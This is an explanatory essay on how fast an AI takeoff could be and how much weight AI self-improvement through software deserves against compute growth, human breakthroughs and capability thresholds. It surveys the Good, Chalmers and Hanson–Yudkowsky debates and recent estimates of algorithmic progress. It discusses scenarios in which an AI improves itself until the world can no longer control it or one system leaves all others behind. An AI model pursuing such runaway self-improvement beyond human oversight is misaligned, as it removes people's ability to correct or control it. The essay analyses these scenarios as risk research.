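# How Much Weight AI Self-Improvement Through Software Deserves Among the Routes to a Fast Takeoff

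## What is a fast takeoff, and by which routes could one happen?

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is fast if it lasts months or less, and slow if it lasts years or decades. "Foom" is an informal name for an extremely fast takeoff, which people usually picture as one system improving itself until the rest of the world can no longer control it.

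The speed matters because it sets how long anyone has to respond. Over decades, governments could adapt and developers could test each system before building a stronger one, but a few weeks would be too short for either. The best-known explanation of how AI could advance that quickly goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design even cleverer machines. Some other explanations don't require self-improvement. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a forum post that collects competing uses of the term, reports that even Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer most closely tied to the idea of foom, later suggested that foom did not depend on AI improving itself.

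### Measuring the speed

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long a machine takes to go from roughly human-level intelligence to intelligence vastly greater than that of all present-day humanity combined. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A takeoff of six months, which most people would now call fast, is moderate on Bostrom's scale, so older arguments about "fast takeoff" often concern something more extreme.

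This measure has no clear starting point, because AI systems overtake people at some tasks long before others rather than reaching human level on a single date. One solution is to measure how long AI takes to go from being able to do one share of human work to being able to do a larger share. Tom Davidson, a researcher who models takeoff, estimated in 2023 that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within a year after that, as *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports.

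*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defines takeoff speed by world output instead. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles within some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins, and fast if no such period comes first. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. An economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be an upheaval. The four-year period must end first because any growing economy that doubles in one year has also at least doubled over the four years ending on the same day. Without this condition, every takeoff would count as slow.

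Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research project AI Impacts, checked whether any past change in growth was faster than slow in this sense. He took estimates of world output since prehistory and looked for times when output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled within four times as many. He found two cases. Output doubled between 4,000 and 3,000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, though records for that period are sparse. The Industrial Revolution was not abrupt enough to qualify.

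Small details can also change the result of the test. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a scenario in which AI substitutes perfectly for human workers and its output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Over the four years before that doubling began, AI output rose from one eighty-first of human output to equal it, and total output grew by a factor of about 1.98. This is just short of a doubling, so the takeoff barely counts as fast. If human output had meanwhile grown by even 1% a year, total output would have more than doubled over those four years, and the takeoff would count as slow even though AI output grew at the same rate.

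A third approach measures a burst of progress by how many years the previous trend would have taken to produce it. Katja Grace used this measure in her study of abrupt changes in technology. If a score that normally rises ten points a year rises forty in one year, it has made four years of progress in that year. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026, similarly defines an intelligence explosion as the compression of years of AI progress into months or less. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, write of a century of progress in just a few years, but they mean progress in technology generally, which would require work in laboratories and factories as well as data centres.

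Counting compressed years is the most useful of these measures for comparing routes, because it doesn't require dating human-level AI and it works before any effect shows up in economic statistics. But the result depends on the baseline. Someone extrapolating from the eighteenth century would have found the whole nineteenth century surprisingly fast.

### The inputs to AI progress

Developing a new model takes research labour, which is the work of thinking up improvements, writing code and interpreting results. It also takes experiment compute, the computation researchers use to test their ideas. Together, these produce better algorithms, the methods by which a model learns and runs. Developers then apply the algorithms to data, such as text, worked problems or examples generated by other models, using training compute, the computation that produces the model itself.

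AI companies seem to spend much less on compute for final training runs than on compute for the rest of their research and development. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated for the research organisation Epoch AI that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final training runs of released models. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, generating data and models that were never released. These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs may account for a larger share of the actual calculation. The estimates also cover only three companies. Still, a company whose chips mostly run experiments can quickly raise its training compute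 by moving chips from experiments to training, though it then learns less about what to do next.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 units of compute. A year later, it trains another with 500 units, using improved methods that need only a third as much compute to reach the same result. The new run is worth 500 × 3 = 1,500 of the old units, so effective compute has grown fifteenfold. This calculation assumes that the improved methods help equally at every scale, but real methods may not.

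*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) roughly estimates that, in recent years, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced one jump in capability as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, two of OpenAI's language models. When effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, such a jump takes about two and a half years. A fast takeoff would fit several of these jumps into one year, if this relationship continues to hold.

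### Four routes

In the software loop, AI improves AI algorithms, and the better AI then does more or better research on algorithms. Davidson and colleagues take as their central case a leading AI company that has fully automated its research and engineering. GovAI notes that only thousands of people now do frontier research, while copies of an AI system running in parallel could add the equivalent of millions. These copies might propose changes to the training method, test them on small models and use the successful ones in the next large model, which would then take over the research. The main delay in the loop is training a new leading model, which takes about three months. Improvements made after the main training run take much less time.

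Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies the term "recursive self-improvement" to AI building an entirely new system, not only to a program editing its own files. The term also covers every stage from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it. The paper also points to an ambiguity in what improves. In many models of the loop, efficiency improves, so the same chips run more and more AI researchers, each no cleverer than before. That is an explosion in the amount of labour, whereas Good had an explosion of intelligence in mind. A company with automated researchers could pursue either.

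The loop also does not have to keep accelerating to matter. If automation made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, a year of progress would take about five weeks. That pace would meet the definition of a fast takeoff for as long as it lasted.

Faster growth in computing power is another route, and the simplest version is to spend more money. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. A developer can grow for a while by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, most of which probably do not serve the leading developers. After that, the worldwide build-out of AI computing power has to speed up, and investment in it is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

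Davidson and colleagues also describe AI doing the research of Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. Better chips would run more and better AI, which would design better chips. Factories can start printing a new design within weeks, but producing enough new chips to match the existing stock might take around a year. Later, robots could mine the materials and build and run the factories, and each new factory would supply chips for AI that designs better robots. Factories take years to build, so this loop would start slowly. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* presents a 2026 economic model with another feedback loop, in which higher output pays for further research. In the model, research in one sector also raises productivity in others.

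A discovery by people could also set off the jump. If a small team found a training method a thousand times more efficient than the current one, it could use the method in its next training run, because the data centres and the data would already exist. Such a stock of unused hardware, data or known methods is called an overhang, and it would allow one idea to cause a sudden change. The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* recounts a version of this possibility raised by Bostrom, in which progress could be abrupt if a last key insight arrived when everything else was ready. Christiano contrasted a breakthrough within a small group with continuous acceleration, and thought continuous acceleration more likely.

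The remaining route is a threshold past which abilities jump. A developer trains a somewhat larger model by the usual method, without needing a new idea, and the result is far more capable. For example, an AI agent that makes one uncorrected error an hour cannot finish a month-long project, while one that notices and repairs its errors might finish most such projects, and a modest improvement could separate the two. *AI Takeoff*, an old wiki entry, cites the standard analogy, Yudkowsky's point that humans and chimpanzees differ only slightly in their genes but hugely in what they can do. An overhang could also enlarge this kind of jump, if a system that becomes able to understand what it reads can then absorb a whole civilisation's writing.

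The routes can depend on one another. A human discovery might produce the first AI good enough to start the software loop, and the loop might later run short of chips and need new factories.

### Better algorithms without self-improvement

People invented nearly all the algorithms behind today's AI, so evidence that better algorithms drive AI progress doesn't show that AI improving itself drives it. However large the measured rate of algorithmic progress is, it only measures how much the methods improved, regardless of who improved them.

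When AI designs a better chip, it contributes to its own improvement, but the gain counts as hardware. Evidence for the software loop therefore has to show both that algorithms improved and that AI's work made them improve sooner. AI's share of the tasks is not enough to establish the second point, because AI could write most of a laboratory's code and still bring its results forward by only a week. To measure the speedup, we need to compare the pace of progress with the pace the same people would have kept with the same chips but without AI.

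### What "more important" can mean

Someone who ranks the software loop above the other routes could mean that it is more likely to cause a fast takeoff alone, with every other input growing at its ordinary pace. They could also mean that software contributes more of the total progress, that it contributes more of any acceleration, or that the software loop will take effect first.

The two claims about shares sound alike and can have opposite answers. Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, as in the example above. Because the two multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is by logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

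log 5 / (log 5 + log 3) ≈ 0.59

Compute supplies about 59% of progress and algorithms about 41%. If algorithmic efficiency grew fourfold a year while compute kept growing at its current rate, effective compute would grow twentyfold a year instead of fifteenfold. Compute would still supply most of the progress, about 54%, but software would supply all of the acceleration, because only its growth rate would have changed. Someone who looked only at the largest source of progress would miss this change.

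This accounting does not identify causes, so an acceleration can be counted entirely as software progress even if the software loop played no part in it. The amount of AI research labour depends on how many chips run it as well as on how efficient the software is, so the extra algorithmic progress in the example might have come from more chips. It might equally have come from a company hiring more people.

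Davidson and colleagues expect the software loop to start before the loops through chips, because software research happens entirely on computers and AI companies can record their own work and train on it. Chip research depends on slow physical tests and on knowledge that specialists pass from master to apprentice. But they think the software loop is the least likely to sustain itself. Leaving aside obstacles such as regulation or war, they put the chance that a fully automated loop could keep progress accelerating by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The software loop's advantage is speed, since it could go round several times in the years it takes to build a chip factory.

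## How did the first debates about runaway AI rank the routes?

I. J. Good put self-improvement first, but did not limit it to software. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good expected each machine to design a better one in an "intelligence explosion". The argument applies to every part of the machine, and Good even imagined a machine improving itself "out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment", which would now count as hardware growth.

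Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be "ultraparallel", because brains do far more in parallel than the computers of the 1960s did. It would contain a vast artificial neural network that learned from experience through positive and negative reinforcement. The obstacle was money, since simulating a whole brain at ten dollars per artificial neuron would cost about a hundred billion dollars, and Good doubted that backers would put up more than about £100 million.

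I. J. Good thought it fairly probable that if people could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. If so, people could take AI past human level just by spending more, and self-improvement would begin only after that.

### Faster machines and cleverer machines

The philosopher David Chalmers later separated two processes that Good's argument runs together. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, called them a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion. In a speed explosion, computers design faster computers. Suppose that processing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and that AI of human ability takes over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on:

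2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

In a speed explosion, processing speed would in theory become infinite within four years, though physical limits would intervene. The designers would never become more intelligent. In an intelligence explosion, each generation designs a more intelligent successor, which could happen on hardware of constant speed. Chalmers considered the two processes logically independent but thought they would work well together.

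A speed explosion belongs to the hardware route, and an intelligence explosion is closer to the software loop. Chalmers gave software the larger role on the way to human-level AI because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He therefore distrusted forecasts that extrapolated from hardware.

His argument for what happens after human level depends on what he called the proportionality thesis. This says that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If it fails, the process can stall. Suppose that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on:

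1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

Even after endless generations, the machines would be only about 21% more intelligent than at the start. Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he thought the thesis plausible. His evidence was that Alan Turing could design a computer while an average person could design nothing comparable, although the two differ little in intelligence on a scale that runs up to superintelligence. This shows that extra ability can have a large effect once, but not that the effect would repeat in every generation. Chalmers also had hardware as a fallback, because a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still produce some of the effects of an explosion.

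The meaning of "10% more intelligent" is also unclear, and the argument can succeed on one scale and fail on another. Chalmers therefore restated it without referring to intelligence. This version requires only some ability, such as programming, that helps to create systems with more of the same ability. Other abilities would then grow only as far as they depend on this one, so an explosion in programming ability need not bring an equal explosion in scientific or political skill. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a later critique, also begins with the question of which quantity is supposed to grow. It distinguishes the claim that this growth accelerates from the further claim that the acceleration causes a break in human history.

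### An optimiser that rewrites itself

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated these questions in a series of blog posts, later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local" jump in capability. "Fast" meant weeks or hours, and "local" meant that one AI would leave everything else far behind. Hanson objected to the idea that a single project could outrun everyone else, but not to speed as such. Extrapolating from earlier changes in economic growth, he thought the next great innovation might make the world economy double in about a month.

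Yudkowsky's case began with the history of design. Natural selection designs animals and human brains design tools, but the products rarely improve whatever designed them. A well-adapted cat does not make natural selection work better, and the inventors of modern science had the same kind of brain as the first farmers. Yudkowsky called this unchanging designer the "protected meta level". Occasionally an innovation does improve the designer, as sexual reproduction did for evolution and writing did for human thought, and design then speeds up.

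Hanson tested the idea that changes to the designer matter most against history. If it were right, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth much more than farming or industry did, but he judged the three increases to be similar in size. He also doubted that writing caused farming, since few early farmers could write and what they wrote did little to help them grow crops. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson guessed that industry needed networks of specialists, which only a large and dense economy could support.

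Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was reading too much into the scheme. Hanson then asked why a future change to the designer should cause an acceleration if past accelerations had other causes. Yudkowsky could say that an AI rewriting itself would have no precedent, but then history offers little support for his forecast either.

His next premise was that self-rewriting AI would remove the protected level. An AI that understood its own code could redesign everything that does its thinking, with only the machine code and the laws of physics fixed. Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* compares this kind of feedback to compound interest. A $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year brings in $25,000 over fifty years if the owner spends the income. An owner who reinvests it at the same 5% gains about $105,000. His post *Hard Takeoff* puts the difference into equations, where y is ability, t is time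 and m is a constant:

unchanging designer: dy/dt = m, so y grows in a straight line

designer that improves with its own work: dy/dt = my, so y grows exponentially

He thought the real curve could be steeper than an exponential. Engineers whose brains stayed the same had already improved computer chips exponentially, and he argued that it would be odd if the curve kept the same shape once the improving computers did the research. Hanson answered that a system able to change its own design would not necessarily know how to improve it.

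Yudkowsky also had to show that improvements would not become too hard to find. He pointed out that natural selection, under roughly constant pressure, had produced human brains from those of earlier apes without needing exponentially more time for each step. This is some evidence against steeply diminishing returns, but only up to human level. Natural selection also works by blind trial and error, so we can infer little from it about how hard engineers would find further improvements.

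The last premise was that a moderate takeoff is unlikely. Yudkowsky argued that feedback should either fade out or run away, since a pace people could follow would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. One reader replied that m can take any value, so the equation has no threshold separating fast growth from slow. Another asked how anyone who could not predict the curve could rule out a takeoff lasting six months. Yudkowsky answered that human timescales cover a narrow range, and that predicting a takeoff will fall outside that range takes much less precision than predicting how long it will last.

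The second reader answered this well by pointing out that AI development starts at a human pace, because people do the research until the AI is very capable, and that the AI then still depends on the human economy for parts. The disagreement is therefore about how much of the loop still runs at the pace of people and factories when AI takes over the research.

### Other sources of a jump

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky called recursive self-improvement the biggest contributor to a hard, or very fast, takeoff, but "nowhere near being the only such factor". He considered hardware improvement "in some ways the least interesting factor". His post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* describes other ways steady effort can produce a sudden result.

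A cascade happens when one advance makes a different one possible. In Yudkowsky's account, farming led to regular trade, which led to records of debt and then to writing. An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole class of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. In a cycle, the same step repeats and each repetition drives the next, as in his example of the first nuclear reactor.

Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor in Chicago in 1942 from layers of uranium and graphite. Each splitting atom releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. The average number of further splittings each one causes is called k. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi had calculated that k would reach 1 between the fifty-sixth and fifty-seventh layers. When the team withdrew the last control rod far enough, k rose to 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes,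 whereas at 0.9994 it would have died out. Yudkowsky admitted that self-improvement would be less regular than this chain reaction, since a neutron can cause the same event repeatedly but a programmer cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice.

Yudkowsky thought hardware could still contribute to a jump through an overhang, meaning computing power that AI theory couldn't yet exploit. He argued in *Hard Takeoff* that this overhang was so large that getting AI right might cause a "huge, discontinuous jolt". He suspected that a well-designed AI running on a medium-sized computer cluster could think much faster than a person. He also took the gap between chimpanzees and humans as weak evidence that general intelligence has a threshold. Neither the overhang nor a threshold requires AI to improve itself, so his forecast did not depend entirely on the route he ranked first.

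### Why Engelbart's tools did not take over the world

Hanson asked his readers to imagine they were investors considering a company called UberTool, which planned to make tools that would help it make better tools. It would keep the main improvements to itself until it could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson wanted to know what would persuade anyone that this could work.

The closest real case he knew was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help people improve the tools themselves. In 1968, his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. Engelbart had recognised the potential of computers, the century's most powerful invention, earlier than almost anyone, and he led a skilled team for years. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The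 tools did not seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at making tools.

Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that these usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He doubted that even a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He then asked why a small group of AI minds should succeed where UberTool would fail.

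Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak. The tools helped people write and share ideas but did not change the brains that did the thinking. If writing and filing take up a tenth of the time needed to invent a better tool, software that did both instantly would cut the total time by only a tenth. An AI that could improve its own thinking would speed up the other nine-tenths. One comment under *Recursion, Magic*, another of Yudkowsky's posts, asked whether modern office workers could really be only 10% more productive than those with 1950s tools. If computer tools help much more than that, Engelbart's failure is harder to blame on the limits of the human brain.

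The case fits both explanations, so it can't show which is right. A better test would be a company with AI that could do the inventing. On Yudkowsky's account, such a company could pull ahead alone, while on Hanson's it would still need other people's discoveries. Modern AI complicates this test because it learns from an enormous written record. A company can acquire many of a community's small insights in one training run, but not those that nobody has made yet.

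### Hanson's alternative

Hanson thought that what an AI knows matters more than its overall design. He admired Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat and his colleagues entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. If intelligence consists mostly of accumulated knowledge, a better design cannot replace the slow work of gathering it, and many firms can share that work. Yudkowsky thought a better design could make the gathering much faster.

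Hanson thought brain emulation was a more likely source of very rapid growth. Engineers would scan a human brain in detail and run a copy of it on a computer, without needing to understand how intelligence works. Once one emulated worker existed, companies could copy it as quickly as they could build or buy computers, so the labour force could grow far faster than any human population. This explosive growth would come from adding workers and hardware, and would not require the workers to become cleverer.

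Self-improvement could still follow emulation. *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* summarises the argument of Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to the debate, that an emulation project could copy its own engineers and run them faster than human speed. Chalmers later observed that a better emulation is only a more faithful copy of the same brain, so going beyond human intelligence would take some further method. Today's accounts of the software loop describe automated laboratories that have Hanson's cheap copies of skilled workers, but the copies work inside one company on the algorithms that run them, as Yudkowsky expected.

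Hanson also asked what lets one competitor get far ahead of the rest. A few crucial design choices would widen the gap, as would early wins that make later ones easier. Shared standards and leaks of information would narrow it. He attributed the more even spread of farming and industry mainly to information leaking more easily than before, and he thought this was a good sign for the next transition. With shared standards and leaks of information, a fast takeoff might transform the whole economy without giving one AI control of it.

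### Returns on reinvestment

Yudkowsky returned to the argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he asked how much an AI gains by investing its thinking in improving itself. He called this gain the return on cognitive reinvestment. The AI can invest in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which let it do more thinking, and it can use that thinking to find further improvements.

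Suppose the return is constant, so that each unit of improvement lets an AI find k more units. If k is below 1, an initial unit leads to a total of 1 / (1 − k), which is 2 units when k is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9, and then progress stops. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Real returns would change as the easiest improvements ran out, so k might start above 1 and later fall below it.

Yudkowsky looked for evidence in human evolution, chip manufacturing and computer chess, and found each open to several readings. Chips improved at a steady exponential rate for decades, for example, but the industry spent more and more on research to keep the rate up. This could be evidence of strong returns or of each improvement becoming more expensive. He proposed that both sides write down their return curves and state which ones history rules out, and he presented the question as an open problem.

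This position was more cautious than the one from 2008. Computing power and algorithms were now seen as investments in the same process, so their ranking depended on how much each returned. Modern growth models are attempts to estimate these returns from data.

### When the software comes late

In *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010), Shulman and the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg gave a different account of how hardware and software combine. At the time, many forecasters expected AI soon after computers matched the brain's processing power. Sceptics replied that the software might take much longer. Shulman and Sandberg argued that such a delay would make the eventual change more abrupt.

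Suppose software for human-level AI arrives when running one AI worker requires a whole $100 million computer. The developer has one worker, and growth depends on how fast computers get cheaper. Now suppose the software arrives twenty years later, after the price of computing has halved every two years, or ten times in all. The same $100 million then runs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 workers on the first day, or fewer workers at higher speed. So if the software is hard to write, AI should arrive later but the takeoff should be sharper.

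The argument assumes that hardware keeps improving while the software is missing, and that the finished software can use the accumulated hardware. In this scenario, finishing the software triggers the first jump, but the amount of hardware available determines its size. Self-improvement might then extend the jump.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* puts the routes into a single formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

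Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. Bostrom used "crossover" for the point after which the system's own work drives most of its improvement.

Suppose that after the crossover, effort rises in proportion to intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows linearly. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster than exponential. The formula doesn't determine which case holds. Recalcitrance also can't be measured separately from progress, so anyone can explain a slow year afterwards by saying that recalcitrance was high.

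Bostrom argued that recalcitrance might be low, mainly because of overhangs in hardware and content. By content, he meant the knowledge already in libraries and on the internet. Better algorithms could add to either overhang. He concluded that a takeoff would probably be explosive if it came at all. In his account, self-improvement increases the effort that goes into improving the system, and overhangs make the early gains easy.

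### How the predictions fared

Good predicted the form of the technology better than its date. Today's leading systems are large artificial neural networks that run on highly parallel chips, learn partly through reinforcement and handle ordinary language well. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, as Chalmers noted in 2010. Good was also wrong to doubt that people would pay. A hundred billion dollars in 1965 is worth roughly a trillion today, close to what the world now invests in AI computing power each year.

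Brain emulation has not arrived, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* argues that Hanson's position became less relevant because machine learning progressed much faster than brain uploading. It presents Paul Christiano as the main defender of gradual takeoff since then. Hanson's general view of innovation did better, since several companies built systems of similar ability at about the same time, using methods that spread through publications and staff moving between firms. Yudkowsky had expected real AI to come from a small group, but a large industry produced the leading systems.

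The dispute over content and architecture had a more complicated outcome. Language models need huge amounts of text, as someone who stressed content would expect. But they learn from it with a fairly simple and general method, and Cyc's hand-entered knowledge played little part. In the *Hard Takeoff* discussion, a reader called luzr came closest to describing such a system. He suspected that the core code would be small, that a learning process would build the mind from it, and that the result would consist mostly of vast numbers of coefficients and connections. He thought people would already have optimised the core code well, so an AI could gain little by rewriting it.

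Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky stressed scaling, or training the same kind of model with more computing power and data. Developers found that scaling improved performance fairly predictably, and they raised their spending year after year. The factor Yudkowsky had called the least interesting turned out to be central to progress. In these debates, Good came nearest to predicting this when he suggested that doubling the cost might take a machine from human ability to ultraintelligence.

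Scaling also weakened the original overhang arguments. Developers used much of the available hardware to improve weaker systems, so powerful computers did not sit idle until the software was finished. Those systems were also trained on much of the internet long before they could do everything a person can, which used up part of Bostrom's content overhang. A hardware overhang remains in another form. Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy, so a developer that trains a capable model already has the chips to run a great many copies.

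Yudkowsky later said that "reality was far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer on the Eliezer-Robin axis", as Longterm Wiki reports. He argued that Hanson's view should have ruled out GPT-3, since Hanson expected AI to need separate training in many specific fields. But Yudkowsky also came to think that foom might not need self-improvement, citing the program AlphaGo Zero. He thus defended his belief in sudden jumps but gave self-improvement less weight than he had before.

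*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compared the two men's predictions and found that Hanson "probably does a little better" (quoted in Longterm Wiki). Hanson has kept to his position, and in *I Still Don't Get Foom*, his 2014 response to Bostrom's book, he again questioned why one project's improvements to itself should outpace innovation everywhere else. All of this evidence comes from a period when people did most of the research, so it tests the two men's predictions about how AI would develop much better than their predictions about what would happen once AI could redesign itself.

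## How much of AI progress so far has come from better algorithms?

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how quickly better designs could appear, but neither had a measurement of how quickly designs had improved so far. Researchers now estimate that rate by choosing a level of performance and tracking how much training compute developers need to reach it. If matching last year's result takes half as much compute this year, algorithmic efficiency has doubled.

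In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet set a record at recognising objects in photographs. As Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* recounts, Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 popular models in 2020 and found that the best of them matched AlexNet with one forty-fourth of the compute. If we spread the gain evenly over the seven years from 2012 to 2019, we get

44^(1/7) ≈ 1.7

so efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year, doubling roughly every 16 months.

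The share of progress credited to better algorithms depends on the level of performance used for the comparison. Algorithms look unimportant when that level is low, because old designs can reach it with a little more compute. An old design might need an astronomical amount of compute to reach a high level, and nearly all the progress is then credited to better algorithms.

### Estimates for language models

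Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. Few of these had exactly the same score, so the researchers fitted one formula to all of them. A model's error at predicting text falls as the model grows and as it trains on more text:

error = A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. D is the amount of training text, and the other symbols are constants. Ho and colleagues let the contribution of each parameter and each word of text grow by a fixed percentage a year, and looked for the percentages that fitted best. They found that the compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, so efficiency grew nearly threefold a year.

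They also found that growth in compute had contributed more to progress than better algorithms had, and that the algorithms' share had shrunk over time. In an article from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, Besiroglu explained that algorithms had probably kept improving at a constant rate while spending on compute sped up.

The formula assumes that every developer has equally good methods on a given date, which is clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate too high or too low, and that the true rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

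Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a broader measure of ability. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one capability score per model, and related it to training compute:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k is how strongly capability responds to extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Llama, Meta's language models, because each generation used a single training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain in efficiency was

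e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The weak point is k, which is estimated from four models per generation. Using Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold gain a year, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold gain. A lower k means compute explains less of past progress, so the formula attributes more of it to algorithms. Across the three generations, the estimates range from no gain to fiftyfold.

The same numbers give a rough estimate of the share that came from better methods. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 points a year, and better methods alone would have raised it by about 0.3, or slightly more than half. But Ho and colleagues put the plausible range at 0.1 to 0.5 points, or about a fifth to nine-tenths of the total.

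### Catching up and moving ahead

The highest estimates appear in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher chose a series of scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any model before them. The median efficiency gain was 16-fold a year, and an average using Scher's own weights was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60.

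The individual lines ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, and some connected only two or three models. A critic suspected that two models with unusually large compute budgets had driven the result, but withdrew the objection after Scher removed both and still got a median of 16 and a weighted average of 44. But the method can produce absurd estimates when models are released close together. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Repeating that gain every month for a year would multiply efficiency by 5¹², or about 244 million.

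Scher measured catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to repeat what an earlier model did. A fast takeoff depends on frontier progress, which is how much the best models improve because of better methods. Catching up is easier in some ways, because followers know that the result is possible and can train a small model on a larger one's answers, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance and took 3% of the compute.

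However, someone had to train the large model first, and copying its answers doesn't take the small model beyond it. We could therefore use a 60-fold rate of catch-up to estimate how soon many more developers could reproduce today's abilities, but not to forecast the best models by multiplying their effective compute by 60 every year. Progress at the frontier might still be valuable, because if extra compute brings less and less improvement there, better methods may be the only affordable way to go further.

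Progress at the frontier is harder to measure, because measuring it requires knowing how well an old method would have performed with today's compute, and nobody in 2012 trained a model at the scale of 2023.

### Methods that help more at larger scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to fill this gap by training old designs themselves. They first took a small modern language model and undid its improvements one at a time. Most had each increased efficiency less than twofold. Together with the change of basic design since 2012, the improvements had increased it 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold gain they would have given if their separate effects had multiplied. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, the total at small scale stayed below a hundredfold, whereas the 2024 work by Ho and colleagues implied a gain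 of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues think that most of the missing gain comes from changes that help more as the amount of compute grows. The main one is the switch from LSTMs, networks that process text one word at a time, to transformers, which relate all the words in a passage to one another at once and which underlie today's language models. For an easy target, a transformer needed about an eighth of the compute an LSTM did. For a harder target, it needed a twenty-ninth. When they extended the two curves to the scale of 2023, the transformer's advantage grew to 352-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text added a factor of 3.7, and everything else added 2.6:

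352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

This works out at about 2.1-fold a year. Measured in logarithms, the two changes that depend on scale supply 88% of it.

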